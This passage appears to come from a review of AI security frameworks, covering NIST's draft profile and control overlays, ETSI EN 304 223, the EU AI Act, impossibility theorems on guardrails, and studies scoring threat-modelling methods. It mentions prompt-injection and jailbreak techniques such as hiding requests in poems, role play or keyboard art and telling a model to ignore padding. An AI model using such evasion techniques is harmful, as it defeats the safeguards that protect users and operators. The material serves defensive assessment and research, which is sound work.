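The draft's list of models, keys and agents appears only in the "defend" column. For the same outcome, the "secure" column has no new practice, only a warning that AI inside purchased software can be hard to spot. A team that read only the "secure" column would miss the more useful advice.

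Neither inventory entry mentions prompts, although the draft's introduction lists them among the components to secure. The shop's email assistant has its £50 refund limit written in its standing instructions, so an edit to them could cost as much as a faulty software update. The shop should add these instructions to its inventory and track their versions.

The third outcome is harder to reach for a learned component than for ordinary software. Megas and colleagues warn that the effect of changing a model can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. With monthly retraining, the shop would need to automate most of this testing.

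The draft appeared on 16 December 2025 with a warning that it might change significantly. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that the January discussion covered the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms and ideas for practical use cases. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026 NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A company can use the draft for ideas, but a contract requiring compliance with it would depend on an unfinished text. The framework itself is stable enough that NIST, NSA and CISA cite its outcomes throughout their October practices for agents.

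### Overlays for specific controls

A team that has chosen an outcome still has to decide what to do. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains specific security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it with added advice for a particular use. NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI in January. The method has three steps:

1. Match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy to controls in the catalogue.
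2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have. NIST assumes it has put in place the catalogue's standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate harm.
3. Adapt controls to the use in question.

Under the least-privilege control, for example, the outline suggests giving the programs that train, run and monitor a model separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs. Vulnerability scans should also follow any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. The advice on denial of service includes cases where uncontrolled retraining overloads the owner's own system.

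Six of the 11 sample controls in the outline are outside the standard set, including threat modelling by developers. An organisation could therefore have every control in the standard set without asking the developers of its fraud model for a threat model.

The planned overlays cover different situations. The predictive overlay covers a system that forecasts equipment failures and another that screens job applicants, each with a model run in-house or by a vendor. The generative overlay covers assistants built on language models. NIST plans to treat single agents and groups of agents separately, and ExecutiveGov gives the example of an office assistant that creates calendar entries. Another overlay is for AI developers. NIST intends each overlay to have its own set of controls, and an organisation with several kinds of AI can combine the overlays.

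Only the predictive outline contains any controls so far, so the other differences are partly guesswork. Least privilege, for example, might mainly limit which data the fraud model can read, whose files the document-reading assistant can retrieve, and how much the stock agent can spend.

NIST planned to issue the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline.

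### A European standard and a legal duty

In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to end of life. One principle is to document data, models and prompts, so it covers the standing instructions that NIST's inventory entries leave out. Another covers disposal, so when the shop retires its fraud model, it also has to deal with old copies of the model and the customer data used to train it.

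EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Inputs designed to cause mistakes are the kind of attack that fooled Husky AI and had no clear place in STRIDE.

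The duty covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants normally is, while the shop's fraud model probably isn't. The original Act applied the duty from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider can find the date that applies to its own system in the amended text of the Act.

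Following EN 304 223 doesn't automatically satisfy Article 15. Under the Act, a standard gives a presumption of compliance only if it is a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers. For recruitment tools and most other uses on the high-risk list, the provider assesses compliance itself.

### What an assessment can certify

An assessor can compare the shop's inventory with its network, read the record of changes and watch the team restore an old model. These checks show whether the shop had reached specific outcomes on the date of the assessment. The assessor can also try a set of attacks, but the result covers only those attacks on that version of the system. Certifying that no email could ever make the assistant reveal a private file would take much more.

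Vassilev's argument that no finite set of guardrails could earn such a certificate appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It has four premises:

- The operator has a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones.
- A guardrail is a checker, meaning a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.
- Prompts can be any length, and computing power is unlimited.
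- There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could make a longer one by adding a harmless question about the weather and telling the model to ignore it.

Vassilev uses a later version of Gödel's theorem, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Its true but unprovable statements are about the shortest program that can output a given text. A short program can output a million repetitions of the letter A, but most random texts need a program about as long as the text itself.

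1. Choose a length, such as one million bits. The number of programs up to this length is finite, and each outputs at most one prompt.
2. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, some of them can be output only by longer programs.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this fact for some prompt. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a pair, and output the prompt.
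4. The search program would be short. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, and if the rest took 10,000 bits, the total would be 10,020.
5. A program far shorter than a million bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs a longer one. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof alone, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The proof applies to this policy too, but a simple filter can enforce it perfectly. The conclusion also requires assuming that no checker can reliably recognise the prompts that a realistic policy forbids.

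The evidence for that assumption comes from language and experience. In Vassilev's example, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption banks use. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role play or a picture made of keyboard symbols. The word filter fails for the same reason, since someone can ask about explosives without using the word "bomb".

Real models limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list could in principle classify them all. Such a list is infeasible, because even 100 characters chosen from 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ texts. Vassilev offers a second proof for this situation, but it is weaker. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker's failure to prove it is not a shortcoming.

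### Monitoring and updating

To follow NIST's June advice on continuous monitoring and updating, organisations should employ red teams that constantly look for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what the teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

This is good advice, but the proof adds little to the case for it. Researchers had already broken many published defences, and OWASP already tells developers to assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed. The proof also does not distinguish an assistant that fails after five attempts from one that fails after five million, although the shop would have good reason to prefer the second. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to construct a prompt, but it also does not show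 defenders how to choose an update.

An assessor could instead report how many hours a skilled red team needs to find a working attack, and repeat the test after each update. If the time rose from two hours to two hundred, the guardrails would probably have improved, at least against the methods that team knows.

Continuous updating also makes change management harder because every new guardrail is a change to the system. A filter that stops a new attack may also block ordinary emails from suppliers. A shop that updates its guardrails weekly would have to test them weekly too, and an annual assessment would soon be out of date.

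### A theorem about programs

Pérez-Acle (2026) published a related theorem in November in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the theorem's setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

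Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can prove a violation by running the program until the safe opens. But suppose a program looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Running it for a million steps without the safe opening doesn't prove that the safe will stay closed. No set of checks can approve every program that never opens the safe without also approving one that does, because such checks could be used to identify every computation that never ends, which Turing showed to be impossible.

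| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes, but for some programs the check takes about as long as the limit |

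This theorem reaches its conclusion more directly than Vassilev's, because the statement nobody can always prove is the safety property itself. But its scope is different, since it covers programs that can run for an unlimited time and doesn't cover the meaning of a customer's email. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how often real agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty arose mainly with programs built to cause it. Its rarity in other programs is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may build one that causes it.

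The gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing any program it can't certify, though this means also refusing some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's practical target is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. For the shop's stock agent, the list might contain only programs that read stock levels and fill in an order form, with no commands for payments or network connections. If the ordering system also rejects any order above £500, an assessor can check that limit in ordinary code without predicting what the model will write.

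## Tests of how well the frameworks find threats

An assessor can check whether a company follows a framework, but not whether the framework leads people to the right threats. To test that, researchers have people or a program apply a method, then compare the threats they report with a list of true threats.

### Precision, recall and productivity

A reported threat that is on the list is a true positive (*TP*). A reported threat that isn't on it is a false positive (*FP*), and a listed threat that nobody reported is a false negative (*FN*). Researchers use these counts to calculate three measures:

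*precision* = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

*recall* = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

*productivity* = *TP* / hours worked

Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats analysts find. Suppose specialists agree that the online shop faces 20 real threats, and two teams review it.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 12 | 40 |
| Real threats among them | 9 | 16 |
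| Hours worked | 2 | 4 |
| Precision | 9 / 12 = 75% | 16 / 40 = 40% |
| Recall | 9 / 20 = 45% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Productivity | 4.5 an hour | 4 an hour |

Team A wastes less of the developers' time but misses 11 threats, while Team B misses only 4. If someone later discovers five more real threats that neither team reported, recall falls to 36% for Team A and 64% for Team B. Precision stays the same, because calculating it only requires judging each reported threat. Calculating recall requires a complete list of real threats, which is much harder to get, so many studies leave recall out.

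Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, write that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done", an agreed point at which the work is complete. For an experiment they piloted with 41 students, they wrote their own list of threats, half of them bogus. One bogus threat is that an outsider could submit code to a GitHub repository. They reject it because GitHub's branch protection rules would prevent this, but owners have to set up those rules. Even a carefully prepared answer key can therefore depend on an assumption about the system.

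Long lists of known threats also have gaps. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models, but it included some plausible threats that weren't on the list, which strict scoring would count as errors.

### Students using two forms of STRIDE

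*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared STRIDE's element and interaction approaches on a conventional home monitoring system. The participants were 45 master's students, most of them new to threat modelling, who worked in 22 teams. The original experiment had 110 students, who worked in larger teams and had about four hours for the task instead of two.

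| | By element | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in the replication | 12 | 10 |
| Correct threats per team | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| False positives per team | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats an hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision in the original experiment | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Correct threats an hour in the original experiment | 4.35 | 3.27 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or productivity. The replication also couldn't establish that the two approaches are equally good. One team in the interaction group accounts for most of the replication's gap in productivity. It found ten correct threats in under an hour, along with 30 false positives. Without that team, the group would average about 2.8 correct threats an hour.

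Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if it had no description, and at least one team in each group submitted many such entries, so some false positives reflect incomplete write-ups more than poor judgement. Students in both experiments found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats of the other four types.

The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so it can't settle whether Jaal and Bahsi are right that the element approach covers more.

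### Software with known flaws

Some developers build deliberately insecure applications so that people can practise breaking into them. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the known flaws in two of these applications as its list of true threats. One is a cloud service with 7 flaws, and the other is a banking application with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

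ThreMoLIA's developers compared their tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's threat modelling tool. An expert decided which flaws the reported threats covered. Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws and none of the 10 in the AI support. ThreMoLIA covered 65, including all 10. That total counts its best result for the bank, which combined two sets of runs that used extra project documents. When ThreMoLIA had only the diagram for the bank, its total was 53, still clearly more than Microsoft's 39.

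The test doesn't penalise false positives, so a tool that listed every known type of flaw for every application would score 100%. Adamov and colleagues reply that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. The two applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The team renamed the applications to reduce this problem, but a model might still recognise the design.

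### Small trials on AI systems

Trials of AI frameworks with human participants are much smaller than the STRIDE experiments. *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2022) describes an ATT&CK-style catalogue built from 860 research papers and tests it with six AI engineers who were not security professionals. The engineers had to find attacks and mitigations for a self-driving car's object recognition system. One group could use older taxonomies and the internet, and the other could use only the new catalogue.

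| Share of correct answers found | Older taxonomies and internet | New catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | 75% | 100% |
| Concrete attack methods | 3% | 39% |
| Types of mitigation | 69% | 100% |
| Concrete mitigations | 5% | 50% |

The catalogue seems to have helped mainly with specific methods, since the other group already knew most of the general types. The figures measure recall, so they depend on the list of correct answers, and Fazelnia and colleagues don't explain how they compiled that list. If they took the answers from their catalogue, the test partly measured whether people could look things up in the catalogue.

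The test also had only six participants. If each group had three members, chance alone would put the three best performers in the catalogue group one time in 20. The gap in concrete methods is large enough to justify a bigger trial, but 39% isn't a reliable estimate of what other engineers would achieve.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats once its user has drawn a system and labelled its assets. Four experts analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and listed 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of two software graduates and a pharmacist.

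The pharmacist succeeded despite having trouble identifying the assets, which suggests that much of the success came from the tool's list of threats. That list contains 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts. A user who accepted every suggestion would have perfect recall, but if only the experts' 44 threats were relevant, precision would be 46%. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report precision, and they had no comparison group working without the tool.

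The trial shows that some non-specialists can reproduce an expert list with this help. It was too small to estimate how many would, because four successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Even if only half of all data scientists could do it, two chosen at random would both succeed a quarter of the time.

In another kind of test, people judge whether a framework's results are right. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) tried their automated risk ranking on six machine learning systems in real use, including one that scores product reviews. The people who worked on each system agreed with the five threats ranked highest for it, and three experts rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts agreed on their scores together, and nobody wrote an independent list of threats before seeing the ranking, so the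 test could easily overlook a threat that the ranking had missed. *Auspex* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its experts judged whether AI-generated threats to their systems were realistic.

### The same tool against a different list

ThreMoLIA, the ATT&CK-style catalogue, ThreatFinderAI and FRAME were all tested by their own developers, who also chose the list of answers or the people who judged the results. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods designed by other people. It applies each one to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports, then compares the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications.

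| OWASP entry | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
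| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth entry, on vectors and embeddings, didn't apply to this system, so ThreatFinderAI covered four of nine entries. In the 2024 trial, some of its users had found every relevant threat. The two results don't conflict, because the researchers used different systems and lists, but they show how much a score depends on the list. The gaps matter in practice, since better output handling would have stopped EchoLeak.

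The scope of the analysis may explain some of the gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined only the processes that use a language model and the data flows into and out of them, so they could have missed problems elsewhere in the system. They also counted only clear matches with OWASP entries.

Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading the results, but did not apply the methods themselves. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three with software support. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". For regular use, they wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing work-tracking system.

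### What practitioners report

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The p-values (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed) were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security background. For machine learning background they were 0.101 and 0.056, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

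The contrast between the two backgrounds is weaker than it looks, because the p-values of 0.035 and 0.056 are close together and the sample is tiny. The team also ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008, which neither result for security background meets.

When asked about STRIDE, the professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical threats to models. Most were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Giving elevation of privilege low priority could be a mistake for a team building agents, because an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage an attacker can do. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, and the survey asked about models rather than agents.

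In a separate study, 15 students tried two hacking exercises designed to teach about machine learning and data poisoning. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study didn't test whether the students could find threats in a new system.

### Comparisons of coverage

Researchers also compare frameworks without asking anyone to use them. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from a public database into a new taxonomy with nine categories, and every incident fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for 7 (5%).

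Broad categories make a perfect fit easy to achieve. A taxonomy with a single category would also cover all 133 incidents, but it wouldn't help anyone find a threat. A more useful test would check whether two people, working separately, put the same incident in the same category. Huwyler also claims wider coverage than ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and the threat landscape from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The claim is plausible because the new taxonomy includes bias and gradual loss of accuracy as well as attacks, but Huwyler doesn't report how many of the 133 incidents the other frameworks would cover.

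*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to systems with several agents. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%. This figure looks like an average score on the paper's three-point scale, as a percentage of the maximum. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The figure probably isn't the share of threats covered, because the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category.

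The list of threats is also open to question. A language model generated about 1,700 candidates, and one certified specialist did the initial review. The prompts specified threats that don't affect single models, so a general framework was bound to score lower than one written for agents.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a competing framework, lists agent coordination among the gaps in ATLAS. MITRE has since added many case studies of agents to ATLAS.

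### Whether reviews prevent attacks

Finding a threat helps only if someone fixes the weakness behind it, and a team with a long list of weaknesses may fix less serious ones first. No study has yet measured whether systems reviewed with one of these frameworks suffer fewer successful attacks than similar systems reviewed without it.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of systems suffer a successful attack each year, and a framework halves this to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to assign the framework at random, because companies that choose one may already spend more on security. They would also need a reliable way to count attacks, since victims often don't notice them or don't report them.

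A smaller experiment could use a red team instead of real attackers. Several teams would build the same document-reading assistant, half of them using a framework. The red team would attack every version without knowing which ones were built with a framework. Researchers could then compare how many attacks succeeded and how long they took.
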